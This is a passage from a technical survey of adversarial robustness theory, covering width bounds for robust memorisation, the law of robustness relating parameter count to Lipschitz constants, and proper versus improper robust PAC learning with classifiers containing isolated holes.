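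The lower bound on width holds in the ℓ∞ norm without weakening. For data with CIFAR-10's dimension and ratio, it requires about 260 units in the first layer, or 800,000 weights including zeros. Above a ratio of 1/2, the bound jumps to the full input dimension, d. If the first layer has fewer than d units, the input can move along some line through the origin without changing the layer's output. A vector along that line can be scaled so that its largest coordinate is 1/2. Each of its coordinates is then within 1/2 of the corresponding coordinate of some unit vector, so the network cannot robustly separate that unit vector from the origin at a ratio above 1/2. Kim and colleagues report that Yu, Gao and Zhang had proved the same width requirement for ratios of at least 0.8.

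SVHN has a ratio of 0.66 and 3,072 input dimensions, so the bound is 3,072 units and about 9.4 million weights. This bound applies to a dataset made of the unit vectors and the origin, with extra points added to match SVHN's size. Fitting the actual SVHN images robustly may take far fewer units and weights.

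## Smooth fits to noisy data and the number of parameters

The lower bounds on robust memorisation concern the hardest dataset of a given size. The law of robustness instead covers almost every dataset drawn from certain distributions, and it measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant of the fitted score. According to this law, if a model with p parameters fits n noisy labels in d dimensions too closely, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

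√(nd/p).

About n parameters are usually enough to fit n labels. Fitting them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant of order 1, takes about nd.

A model fits the data too closely when its training error is clearly below the noise level σ². The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and the error is the average squared difference between score and label. The noise level is the average variance of the label once the input is known, and no function of the input has a lower expected error. Suppose the correct labels are 1 and −1, but 10% of them are flipped at random. The best possible score is then 0.8 or −0.8, with an expected error of 0.36. A model with a training error clearly below 0.36 has fitted some of the flips.

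### From two-layer networks to general models

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured the law for networks with one hidden layer of k units. Their conjecture is that any such network has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/k) if it fits coin-flip labels at random points on the unit sphere. Each unit has about d weights, so p is about kd and the two formulas agree.

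A network with n units can fit n labels smoothly. Random points in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a unit that computes 10·ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9) outputs 1 at the training point xᵢ and 0 at all the others. A network with one such unit per example, each given the sign of its example's label, fits all the labels with a Lipschitz constant of 10. About n/d units are enough to fit the labels, but for a network that small the conjecture gives a Lipschitz constant of order √d.

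Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proved the conjecture when n is about as large as d, using a projection argument like the one that gives the width bound for robust memorisation. Projecting onto k dimensions shrinks the typical distance between examples with opposite labels to order √(k/d). The score still has to change by 2 over that distance, so the Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(d/k).

They also trained networks on 10,000 random examples in 10 to 5,000 dimensions and recorded the largest gradient at 1,000 random points. As d increased, the largest gradient stayed roughly constant for networks with n units and grew in proportion to √d for networks with 10n/d units. Gradients at sampled points give only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so the experiment is better evidence that small networks are steep than that large ones are smooth.

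*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) settled the conjecture for two-layer networks with bounded weights. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version for almost any kind of model, including deep networks. It has three premises:

- The parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and a small change in them changes the score only slightly.
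- The input distribution satisfies isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function is nearly constant on most inputs.
- The labels are noisy, so σ² is above 0.

If these hold, then with high probability every model in the class with a training error of at most σ² − Δ has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

(Δ/σ)√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors.

For a dataset the size of MNIST (n = 60,000 and d = 784) with random inputs and coin-flip labels, an exact fit has Δ = σ = 1. The formula gives 28 for p = 60,000 and 1 for p = 47,040,000. A score that equals 1 or −1 on the data and has a Lipschitz constant of 28 is guaranteed to be robust only up to a radius of 0.036. The random points are about 1.4 apart, so that radius is about a twentieth of half the distance between them.

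The bound is nearly tight, because about nd parameters are enough. Placing a smooth bump of height yᵢ around each training point gives a fit with a Lipschitz constant of order 1, and storing the bumps takes n(d + 1) numbers, as many as the training set contains. However, this model is useless on new inputs, because a new input is at a distance of about 1.4 from every training point, outside all the bumps, and so gets a score of 0.

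### Why a smooth function can hardly match noise

Isoperimetry limits how often a function f with Lipschitz constant L strays from its mean:

P[|f(x) − mean of f| ≥ t] ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)).

The constant c is 1 for normally distributed inputs with variance 1/d in each coordinate. For d = 784 and L = 5, a function with mean 0 has an absolute value of at least 1 with a probability of at most 3 in 10 million.

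Suppose someone picks f before seeing the data, and the 60,000 labels are half 1 and half −1. If f has mean 0, it must be 1 away from its mean at every training point to fit the labels. A different mean makes one label easier to fit and the other harder, and does not raise the bound for all the points together. The probability that f fits every label is therefore at most about e^(−899,000).

By a union bound, the probability that any function in a class of N fits is at most N·e^(−899,000). A network with p weights of 16 bits each can compute at most 65,536^p functions, or about e^(11.1p). With fewer than about 81,000 weights, it almost certainly cannot fit these labels with a Lipschitz constant of 5 or less. The general law follows because the exponent is about nd/(2L²) and log N is proportional to p, so a fit requires p to be at least of order nd/L².

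The constants make a large difference. For p = 60,000, the same calculation gives a Lipschitz constant of at least 5.8 instead of 28. At about 1.06 million weights, or 18 per example, it gives only 1.4. Every fit has a Lipschitz constant at least that large anyway, because the score has to change by 2 between points that are 1.4 apart. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves the general theorem with explicit but unoptimised constants. For p = 60,000, its lower bound is at most 0.03. With one parameter per example, the bound exceeds 1.4 only above about 2 million dimensions.

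When labels are only partly noise, Bubeck and Sellke write each as its expected value given the input plus a noise term. A function can beat the noise level by Δ only if the average product of its score and the noise is at least Δ/4. For a single function with its mean subtracted, this average is typically of order σL/√(nd). The largest such average among e^p functions is about √p times greater, so it reaches order Δ only if L is at least of order (Δ/σ)√(nd/p).

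Real-valued parameters make the class infinite, so the proof restricts them to a fine grid. The premise about parameters ensures that the nearest grid point gives almost the same function. For a network with D layers, the bound becomes √(nd/(Dp)), although the dependence on D almost disappears if the weight matrices are not too large. If only s parameters are non-zero, s replaces p apart from a logarithmic factor, so training a large network and then compressing it does not avoid the law.

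### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments by Madry and colleagues, in which networks became robust on MNIST with roughly 200,000 to 3 million parameters. If d counts all 784 pixels, nd is 47 million. They instead assume that the images have an "effective dimension" of 15 to 150, because most combinations of pixel values never occur. This gives about 1 to 10 million parameters.

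For ImageNet, they use 14 million images with about 200,000 numbers each and an effective dimension roughly a hundred times smaller. They estimate that a robust model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas networks previously trained for robustness on ImageNet had 100 million to 1 billion. They suggest that robust ImageNet models may not have existed yet because the networks were too small, but call the comparison "highly speculative".

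The ImageNet figure depends almost entirely on the guess about dimension. Bubeck and Sellke cite a study that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40. With that value, nd is 560 million, and networks of that size already existed. Bubeck and Sellke say such estimates may be too low for this purpose, because data confined to a smaller region behave as if they had more dimensions. For example, shrinking a sphere to radius r raises its effective dimension from d to d/r². Without an agreed way to measure effective dimension for images, the law does not give a definite network size.

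### If the labels are not noisy

Without noise, the law gives no lower bound, because the class may contain a small, smooth function that fits every label, such as ‖x‖ − 2 on the task with two circles.

The bound is weak when there is little noise, because an exact fit has Δ = σ² and the formula becomes σ√(nd/p). If 2% of labels are flipped, σ is 0.28, and the number of parameters needed for a Lipschitz constant of order 1 falls from 47 million to 3.7 million. Bubeck and Sellke propose treating the hard part of a task as noise, which for MNIST would be the couple of percent that good models get wrong. This is an interpretation that they do not prove. They believe that a law may hold without noise, but that proving it would require considering how training algorithms behave.

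The noise premise also limits what the law implies about hypothesis classes. Suppose the inputs form two normally distributed clusters in 784 dimensions, with centres at distance 1 on either side of a plane and a standard deviation of 0.036 in each coordinate. Each cluster has its own label, but 10% of labels are flipped. A linear classifier that uses this plane needs 784 weights. Its standard error is 10%, the lowest possible, and its robust error at ε = 0.9 is only about 10.2%.

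According to the law, fitting the roughly 6,000 flipped labels among 60,000 examples smoothly takes on the order of 17 million parameters. Those parameters do not improve accuracy on new inputs, because label flips there are independent of the flips in the training data. The law therefore shows that a small model becomes steep if it is trained until it fits the noise, but does not establish Nakkiran's hypothesis (C), that a robust classifier must be more complex than an accurate one. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training at the noise level avoids this steepness, and that Rice, Wong and Kolter had already found that early stopping helps in adversarial training.

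For squared error, the best predictor is the expected label given the input, whatever the hypothesis class, so the noise level is a natural threshold. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, use the fact that the same predictor is also best for Bregman divergences, a wider family of losses. These include cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, so the restriction to squared error is not essential. For a model with K outputs, their lower bound is smaller by a factor of K. For squared error, Peter reduces this factor to √K, and removes it if the noise is independent of the input.

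### If the inputs are not concentrated

Isoperimetry holds for normal distributions, for points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, and for some curved surfaces, where d is the dimension of the surface. It is not known whether it holds for images. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) tested its role on artificial data. When normally distributed inputs had a larger variance, which makes smooth functions vary more, robustness rose less clearly with network width.

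The factor d in the law comes from this premise. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped it and allowed any distribution on a bounded region. For models with bounded weights, their lower bound is of order Δ√(n/p). This is at most of order 1 once there is one parameter per example, so it does not show that a smooth fit needs more parameters than that. A second bound, of order Δn^(1/d), holds for every function, however many parameters it has, but n^(1/d) is only 1.01 for MNIST.

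Isoperimetry also restricts which robust classifiers can exist. The distance from an input to a classifier's boundary, counted as negative on one side, is a smooth function of the input, so it is nearly constant when the inputs form a single isoperimetric cluster. If the classifier also uses both labels equally often, most inputs must lie within order 1/√d of the boundary, however many parameters the classifier has. A classifier can be robust at a larger radius only if the inputs form several clusters, as in the example with the plane.

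Bubeck and Sellke's theorem allows several clusters, but it requires more examples as the number of clusters grows. With its stated constants, 60,000 examples are enough for only one cluster, even if the labels are pure noise. MNIST has ten digits, so the theorem as stated would not apply to it even if each digit formed a perfect cluster. The constants are probably far from the best possible.

Peter relaxes the premise to allow distributions on which smooth functions stray from their means more often, including all suitably scaled log-concave distributions. The formula stays the same, apart from a logarithmic factor in d for log-concave data, but the theorem covers only models with at most about 16 parameters per example. Because of this cap, the theorem does not show that a smooth fit takes nd parameters for these distributions when d is large. Peter proves that some such cap is unavoidable.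 Another extension drops the assumption that examples are independent. The formula still holds for long enough samples if each input depends on the previous one, as in a Markov chain.

### If the weights can be arbitrarily large

The proof counts functions, and the count fails if one parameter can encode unlimited information, as θ does in the classifiers based on sin(θx). Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter that violates the law. The signs of the d coordinates divide the unit sphere into 2^d cells. If there are at most 2^d/100 random examples, with high probability at least three quarters of them are alone in their cells. The parameter is an index into a list of all 2^(2^d) ways to label the cells, so some value correctly labels every example that is alone in its cell.

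The score changes only in thin strips between cells, which keeps its Lipschitz constant at order d^(3/2). For d = 50 and 11 trillion examples, the constant is at most about 35,000, whereas the law with p = 1 would require a constant of order 24 million. The network stores the labels in the index, which can have 340 trillion digits.

The law requires nd parameters, while the VC-dimension argument for robust memorisation gives only √(nd). Weight size also helps explain this difference, because the VC-dimension argument allows weights of unlimited precision. Real networks store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so they form a finite class and the union bound applies directly. The law's condition on weight size therefore does not limit its use in practice.

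The original conjecture, however, placed no limit on the weights. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026), a single-author preprint from July, gives a proof for ReLU and other piecewise linear units, up to one logarithmic factor. Each ReLU unit puts a kink in the score along a hyperplane. Units that share a hyperplane can be merged. For example, 1,000,000·ReLU(x) − 999,999·ReLU(x) becomes ReLU(x). After merging, only one unit has a kink at almost any given point on a hyperplane, so no other unit can cancel it. If the score has Lipschitz constant L, its slope cannot jump by more than 2L, which limits the size of the unit's weight.

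Smooth units have no kinks, so large weights can cancel almost completely. If ψ is a smooth function, [ψ(x + h) − ψ(x)]/h stays close to the slope of ψ as h shrinks, while the weights 1/h grow without limit. For such units, Shmalo proves the conjecture only in some cases with very few units.

### If a steep score is still robust

A small Lipschitz constant is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. On the two circles, the score 100(‖x‖ − 2), clipped to [−1, 1], fits the labels exactly, and no perturbation smaller than 1 changes the predicted label. Yet its Lipschitz constant is 100. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the labels while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. The law only guarantees that the score is steep somewhere, possibly where inputs rarely occur.

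Von Berg and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the average Euclidean distance from an input to the decision boundary. They consider a finite class of classifiers whose size has logarithm p, where p is at least n. Suppose a classifier's training error is lower, by a fixed margin, than the lowest standard error in the class. Then, under isoperimetry and mild conditions on the shape of the regions, its average distance to the boundary is at most of order √(p/(nd)), unless p is so small that a separate term of order 1/√d dominates. Without the shape conditions, the bound is p/(n√d).

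This result does give a lower bound on robust error. For n = p = 60,000 and d = 784, the average distance to the boundary is at most 0.036, ignoring constants, so at most 36% of inputs can be farther than 0.1 from it. At ε = 0.1, the adversary can change the predicted label of every other input, and the classifier must mislabel either the original or the altered version. The robust error is therefore at least 64%.

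The theorem also covers tasks without label noise, but only if the class contains no perfectly accurate classifier.

For infinite classes, von Berg and colleagues replace the distance with the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. This ratio is never larger than the average distance, but it can be much smaller. For the steep score on the circles, the ratio is 0.01, while the average distance is 1. An upper bound on the ratio therefore doesn't rule out a boundary far from the data. For networks with fixed-precision weights, the theorem for finite classes is more informative.

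They also measured robustness in networks that classified at least 99% of their training images correctly. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They estimated the distance to the boundary by increasing the size of an attack until the label changed. The average distance grew with width, including in MNIST networks whose units output only 0 or 1, and then levelled off. They attribute the levelling off to the networks approaching the best classifier of their kind, although the fully connected networks reached only about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images.

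This pattern is consistent with the law but is not a strong test of it. The law concerns the most robust network of each size that fits the data, whereas the experiment measured the networks that training produced. The largest fully connected network had only about 36 million weights, while nd for CIFAR-10 is 154 million. The levelling off therefore occurred well below the size at which the law would stop limiting robustness, if d counts all 3,072 input dimensions.

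The law also concerns the fit to training data, and Bubeck and Sellke call its relationship to robust error on new inputs a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies this question using squared error. If a score with L = 2 exactly fits labels with 10% flips, an adversary with ε = 0.1 can change the score by at most 0.2, so its robust training error is at most 0.04. Its error on new examples is at least the noise level of 0.36, so the gap between the two errors is at least 0.32.

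This gap comes from fitting the noise rather than from the attack, since without an adversary the training error would be 0 and the gap at least 0.36. More and colleagues then derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d), the same as the second bound of Wu and colleagues. For functions with small error, the bound also depends on the perturbation radius. Their results cover all functions with a given Lipschitz constant and do not involve the number of parameters, so its effect on robust error for new inputs remains open.

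## When the learner must output a predictor from outside the class

A hypothesis class can contain a perfectly robust classifier that a learner still fails to find, even with unlimited computing power. Montasser and colleagues construct a class with VC dimension 1 for which no sample size guarantees a low robust error if the learner must output a predictor from the class. They also prove that a learner that may output a predictor from outside the class can always succeed if the VC dimension is finite.

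### Robust learnability

A proper learner must output a member of H, while an improper one need not. H is *robustly PAC learnable* (for "probably approximately correct") if for every α and δ above 0 there is a sample size m such that, on every distribution and with probability at least 1 − δ,

rob(ĥ) ≤ min over h in H of rob(h) + α.

The same m must work for all distributions. In the *realizable* case, the definition covers only distributions on which some member of H has zero robust error.

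The standard proper learner is robust empirical risk minimisation, which picks the member of H with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Adversarial training approximates it. Without an adversary, ordinary empirical risk minimisation learns every class of finite VC dimension, so a designer who cares only about the number of examples never needs a predictor from outside the class.

With an adversary, the guarantee depends on the VC dimension of the robust losses of the classifiers in H. The robust loss of a classifier h is 1 on an example if the adversary can make h mislabel it and 0 otherwise. If the VC dimension of these losses is finite, robust empirical risk minimisation works. Cullina and colleagues had shown that a closely related dimension can be arbitrarily larger than the VC dimension of H. Montasser and colleagues show that when this happens, every proper learner may fail.

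### Classifiers with holes

Suppose the inputs 0 and 10 on the number line both have the correct label +1, and the adversary can move either input by up to 1. The class has four classifiers. Each labels the whole line +1 except for a few single points, called holes, which it labels −1.

| Classifier | Holes | Robust at 0? | Robust at 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | none | yes | yes |
| h₁₀ | 0.1 | no | yes |
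| h₀₁ | 10.1 | yes | no |
| h₁₁ | 0.2 and 10.2 | no | no |

Each point is a hole of at most one classifier, so at most one classifier labels it −1. To label two points in all four ways, the class would need two classifiers that label the first point −1, one for each label of the second. The class therefore has VC dimension 1. But the robust losses have VC dimension 2, because the table contains every combination of "yes" and "no".

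The same construction works for m inputs with non-overlapping perturbation sets. It uses 2^m classifiers, one for each subset of the inputs, and each classifier has a hole near every input in its subset. For m = 10 this takes 5,120 different holes, which always fit because a ball contains infinitely many points. The class still has VC dimension 1, but its robust losses have VC dimension m.

### From two inputs to every sample size

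To show that proper learners can fail, Montasser and colleagues use 3m inputs and keep only the classifiers with holes near exactly m of them. For m = 1, there are three inputs and three classifiers, each with one hole. Suppose the data come from two of the three inputs, equally often. The classifier whose hole is near the third input has a robust error of 0. One example reveals only one of the two inputs, so a proper learner has to guess the other. Half the time it picks a classifier with a hole near that other input, and this classifier has a robust error of 1/2. The learner's expected robust error is therefore at least 1/4.

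With m = 100, there are 300 inputs. The data come from 200 of them, and every classifier has holes near 100 of the 300. A sample of 100 examples leaves at least 100 of the 200 data inputs unseen. The learner can avoid holes near the inputs in its sample, but the sample doesn't determine which of the other inputs belong to the data. On average, at least half of the holes are near data inputs, so the expected robust error is again at least 1/4. Therefore, for some choice of the 200 inputs, the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

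A larger sample would solve this particular task. Seeing all 200 inputs takes about 1,200 examples on average, after which the learner can choose the right classifier. To show that no fixed sample size is always enough, Montasser and colleagues combine the classes for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each built on its own set of inputs. They also make every classifier label the inputs of all the other sets −1. Otherwise a classifier built for another set would have no holes near the data and would be robust there. The combined class still has VC dimension at most 1. Any given sample size is too small for the distributions on the corresponding set, although each of these distributions can be learned from a larger sample.

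### Combining robust fits by a vote

Among the classifiers built for one set of inputs, at most one has a hole at any given point near the data. A majority vote of any three of them therefore labels every such point +1. This makes the vote robust, but it is not a member of the class.

The general learner of Montasser and colleagues also outputs a vote. Let v be the VC dimension of H and v* its *dual VC dimension*, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. That is, v* is the largest number of classifiers in H whose labels take every possible combination as the input varies. In the realizable case, the learner proceeds as follows.

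1. **Fit small subsamples.** For every set of n training examples, where n is of order v, the learner finds a member of H that correctly labels all perturbations of those n examples.
2. **Make the perturbations finite.** The vote has to be right on every perturbation of every training example, and there are usually infinitely many. If two perturbations have the same correct label and every fit from step 1 treats them alike, one can stand for both. At most (e²m/v)^(v·v*) representatives remain.
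3. **Boost.** The learner gives each representative a weight and chooses a fit that is right on more than two thirds of the total weight. It then raises the weights of the representatives that this fit mislabels, and repeats. The number of rounds is of order the logarithm of the number of representatives. At the end, at least 5/9 of the chosen fits are right on each representative, so their majority vote makes no robust errors on the training set.
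4. **Thin the vote.** A suitable selection of order v* of these fits changes the share of correct votes by less than 1/18 at every point. Since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, the majority is still right.

Step 3 needs a suitable fit for any choice of weights. By ordinary VC theory, there are n representatives such that any member of H that classifies them all correctly is also correct on more than two thirds of the weight. Each representative is a perturbation of some training example, and step 1 has already produced a fit that is correct on all perturbations of those examples, so step 3 can use that fit.

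The vote on new inputs is reliable because it depends on few training examples. Order v* fits to order v examples each use only k examples in total, where k is of order v·v*. The other m − k examples act as a test set. If a vote built from a given set of k examples has a robust error above α, it passes this test without a robust mistake with probability at most (1 − α)^(m−k). There are at most m^k ways to choose the k examples, in order, so with probability at least 1 − δ

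rob(vote) ≤ (k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

For k = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 9.3% with 10,000 examples and 1.2% with 100,000. The argument does not require training error to be close to true error for every member of H, a requirement that the classifiers with holes violate.

If no member of H has zero robust error, the learner finds the largest part of the sample that some member fits robustly, then boosts on it. The number of examples needed grows with 1/α² instead of 1/α, up to logarithmic factors.

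### The cost in examples and computation

In the realizable case, the learner needs on the order of

(v·v*/α) log(v·v*/α) + (1/α) log(1/δ)

examples. For linear classifiers, v* is of the same order as v. In general, the only guarantee is that v* is below 2^(v+1), which makes the bound exponential in the VC dimension.

v* can be large. Let the inputs be all strings of 1,024 bits, and let the class contain 1,024 classifiers, each of which outputs a different bit of the string. Its VC dimension v is 10, because labelling 11 points in every way would take 2,048 classifiers. Its dual VC dimension v* is 1,024, because every combination of outputs occurs at some string. The product v·v* is therefore about 10,000.

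This class needs fewer examples than that. In any finite class, a classifier with no robust errors on (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/α examples has a robust error of at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 100 examples are enough here, and the learner can be proper. The exponential bound may therefore be an artefact of the proof. Montasser and colleagues ask whether linear growth in v would be enough. The best known general bounds are still exponential, according to *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025).

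The computation is impractical even for simple classes. With m examples, the learner makes on the order of m^v robust fits and uses time and memory of order m^(v·v*). Linear classifiers in the plane have v = 3 and v* = 2, so 1,000 examples require about 10⁹ fits and 10¹⁸ units of time and memory, ignoring constants.

### How the class grows

The learner replaces H with the class of majority votes over O(v*) members of H. If the members are linear classifiers, each vote is a neural network with one hidden layer of threshold units. By a standard bound, the VC dimension of this larger class is O(v·v*·log v*), so its complexity is still limited by that of H.

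Enlarging the class is not enough by itself. The class of votes contains H, because a vote among identical classifiers equals that classifier. Robust empirical risk minimisation over votes could still return a classifier that makes errors near unseen inputs. The learner succeeds because it builds the vote from a small number of examples.

The classifiers with holes support a version of Nakkiran's hypothesis (A), that robust learning takes more samples, but only for proper learners. They do not support hypothesis (C), because the class already contains a robust classifier. An improper learner needs no data here, because it can always output the constant classifier +1. No member of the class labels a whole ball −1, so on any distribution that some member classifies robustly, every label is +1 and the constant classifier has a robust error of 0. If the designer added the constant classifier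 to the class, a proper learner could also succeed in the realizable case by always choosing it.

### Whether the example is too artificial

The proof uses an ordinary adversary, which can move each input anywhere within a fixed distance. The class is contrived, because nobody would choose one that includes classifiers with isolated holes but leaves out the constant classifier. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether proper and improper learners differ for any neural network architecture of practical interest.

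On digital images, the difference cannot be infinite, because each image has finitely many perturbations. If the class has VC dimension v and the adversary has at most k choices per input, the robust losses have VC dimension of at most order v log k, a result that Ashtiani and colleagues take from Attias and others. Robust empirical risk minimisation therefore works for every class of finite VC dimension. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, each of the 3,072 pixel values has at most 17 options, so k is at most 17^3072 and log₂ k is at most about 12,600. The guarantee may require thousands of times more examples than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues show that proper learners sometimes cannot avoid a factor of log k, whereas the bound for their improper learner does not depend on k.

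The finite-class bound implies that a proper robust learner exists for networks with a million 16-bit weights. For α = 0.1, the bound requires about 111 million examples, far more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

Cullina and colleagues showed that, for linear classifiers and norm-bounded adversaries, robust empirical risk minimisation needs about as many examples as ordinary learning, so the learner does not need a predictor from outside the class.

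### Allowing a slightly larger radius

Isolated holes suggest a weaker goal that might make learning easier. In *tolerant* learning, which Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner introduced in 2023, the learner's robust error at radius ε only has to come close to the lowest robust error in the class at the larger radius (1 + γ)ε. Their first learner needed a number of examples linear in v, but it still relied on a complicated compression scheme.

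In the 2025 paper, Ashtiani and colleagues prove that proper learners can fail even with this allowance. They give each classifier its own prime. Near an input x, the classifier with prime 2 has holes at x + ε/2, x + ε/4, x + ε/8 and so on, while the one with prime 3 has holes at x + ε/3, x + ε/9 and so on. No two classifiers share a hole, so the VC dimension is still 1. The holes get arbitrarily close to x, so every ball around x contains some.

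This improper learner is much simpler than boosting. It robustly fits one member of H at radius (1 + γ)ε, then gives each input the label that this fit assigns to most of the ball of radius γε around that input. The holes have no volume, so they cannot affect the majority label.

For a general class, if the smoothed classifier is wrong at some z within ε of an example x, the original fit is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z. That ball lies inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)ε around x and makes up (γ/(1 + γ))^d of its volume. Each large ball has a finite set of k checkpoints such that any member of H that is wrong on at least half that fraction of the ball is wrong at one of them. The adversary is effectively limited to these k checkpoints, so the bound of order v log k applies.

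The number of examples is then of order

v·(d log(1 + 1/γ) + log v)/α,

up to logarithmic factors and a term for δ. This is linear in v but also grows with the dimension. For CIFAR-10 and γ = 0.1, d·ln(1 + 1/γ) is about 7,400. Ignoring constants, this is an improvement on the worst case for v*, 2^(v+1), once v is at least 12.

Ashtiani and colleagues call the learner "almost proper" because its output is a smoothed version of one member of H. They also describe a variant that gives each input the label that the fitted member of H assigns to the nearest point on a fine grid. This variant works even if no member of H is perfectly robust. Some classes do not need smoothing. Ashtiani and colleagues report that Bhattacharjee and others obtained similar sample sizes in 2023 for classes that meet a "regularity" condition, which excludes isolated exceptions such as holes.

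Unlabelled examples can replace many of the labelled ones. In the realizable case, the learner keeps one member of H for each labelling of the unlabelled sample that H can fit robustly. It then uses the labelled examples only to choose among these members. The number of labels needed depends mainly on the largest number of whole perturbation sets that H can label in every possible way, which is never larger than the VC dimension and can be much smaller.

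### Which classes are robustly learnable

Finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. If the adversary can replace any input with any other, only constant classifiers can be robust. In the realizable case, a single example is then enough to learn the class of all functions, which may have infinite VC dimension.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) found an exact condition for H to be robustly learnable, which Montasser also presents in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023). It uses a graph whose nodes are all the datasets of a given size that some member of H fits robustly. An edge joins two datasets that differ in one example if the two versions of that example have opposite labels and the adversary can turn both into the same input z. A learner that sees z and the other examples has to guess which dataset is real, which amounts to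 choosing a direction for the edge. The class is learnable if the directions can be chosen so that no dataset is rejected on too many edges. A learner that uses the best directions is minimax optimal, meaning that no learner has a substantially better worst-case guarantee.

The same work shows that "local" learners (including the boosting learner), which use only the perturbation sets of the training examples, can be far from optimal. The graph can be infinite, and Ashtiani and colleagues note that nobody has found a simpler condition.

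Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, finds a simpler condition for learning without a fixed data distribution. In each round, the learner sees a perturbed input, predicts its label and then learns the original input and the correct label. Suppose some member of H is robustly correct in every round. The smallest number of mistakes that a learner can guarantee then equals the depth of the deepest binary tree with two properties:

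- Each branching point has two inputs that the adversary can turn into the same z, one for each label.
- For every path down the tree, some member of H robustly gives all the inputs along it the labels of the branches taken.

For the classifiers with holes, the depth is 0, because a learner that always predicts +1 never makes a mistake. For threshold classifiers on the number line, which output 1 from some point t onwards and 0 before it, the depth is infinite. Once the learner has predicted a label for z, the adversary can claim that the original input was z − ε with label 0 or z + ε with label 1, whichever makes the prediction wrong. Each answer narrows the range of possible values of t, but the adversary can continue forever. The difficulty is reversed with random examples, where thresholds are easy to learn properly but no proper learner succeeds on the classifiers with holes.

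If no member of H is always robustly correct, Ashkezari shows that the learner's expected number of mistakes over T rounds exceeds that of the best member by at most order √(T·L·log T), where L is the depth of the tree.

### Efficient algorithms

Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, give an efficient improper learner for linear classifiers. They measure *boundary volume*, the probability that an input lies within distance r of a point the classifier labels differently. Robust error is at most standard error plus boundary volume.

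In this setting, leaving the class can make a predictor less robust. When the labels are noisy, the usual efficient way to learn a linear classifier is polynomial regression, which outputs the sign of a polynomial. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 in each coordinate. A linear classifier has a boundary volume of at most 0.8% at r = 0.01. The sign of the product of 100 coordinates is also the sign of a polynomial, but its boundary volume is about 55% at the same radius. A proper learner would avoid this problem, but Lange and Vasilyan knew of no proper algorithm for their whole family of distributions that runs in less than exponential time in d.

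The algorithm makes its improper output robust in three steps. First, it fits a polynomial under the constraint that random noise rarely changes the polynomial's value much. Second, it turns the polynomial's values into labels by comparing them with a threshold. There may be no single threshold that gives both low error and low sensitivity to noise, so the algorithm cuts the space into four slabs and uses a different threshold in each. Third, it checks random points around each input and flips the input's label if too many of them have a different label. The standard error is within order α of the best linear classifier's, and the boundary volume is of order r + α. The running time is d^(1/α²), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, which matches ordinary polynomial regression.

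The last step does not work for more complicated classes. If the correct region is a band much narrower than r, most points around an input in the band have the other label, so the correction would erase the band. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) avoids this step and covers every function whose boundary volume is at most Kr at every radius r. Its main theorem requires normally distributed inputs.

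Ideally, the algorithm would limit how much a polynomial can change within distance r of an input, but computing that change exactly is NP-hard. Lange and colleagues therefore add a coordinate a, which roughly stands for distance to the boundary, and fit a polynomial Q(x, a) that changes at least as fast with a as it does in any direction of x. Suppose y is within r of x. On the straight path from (x, r) to (y, 0), any increase in Q from moving towards y is offset by the decrease from lowering a. The same argument from below gives

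Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, r).

The difference between the two outer values is easy to compute, and it limits how much the prediction can change near x. The actual algorithm enforces the condition on Q only approximately and then smooths the polynomial.

The output has a boundary volume of order Kr and a standard error within α of the best function in the class. When Kr is at most of order α, the running time is about d^(K²/α²), again up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. K is a constant for Euclidean balls, of order √(log m) for intersections of m halfspaces (a halfspace is the region on one side of a hyperplane), and of order d^(1/4) for convex sets. "Efficient" here means polynomial in d for fixed K and α. With d = 100, K = 1 and α = 0.1, the formula gives 10²⁰⁰ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

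Proper algorithms also exist for some of these classes. Lange and colleagues cite a 2021 proper learner for halfspaces under normally distributed inputs, and 2026 work by Tikhonov and Vasilyan on intersections and other logical combinations of m halfspaces. These learners' outputs are robust because every classifier in these classes has a small boundary volume. But such a learner's accuracy is guaranteed only relative to the best classifier in its own class, which may be less accurate than the best function with the same bound on boundary volume.

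## Two rival explanations: too little data and too little computation

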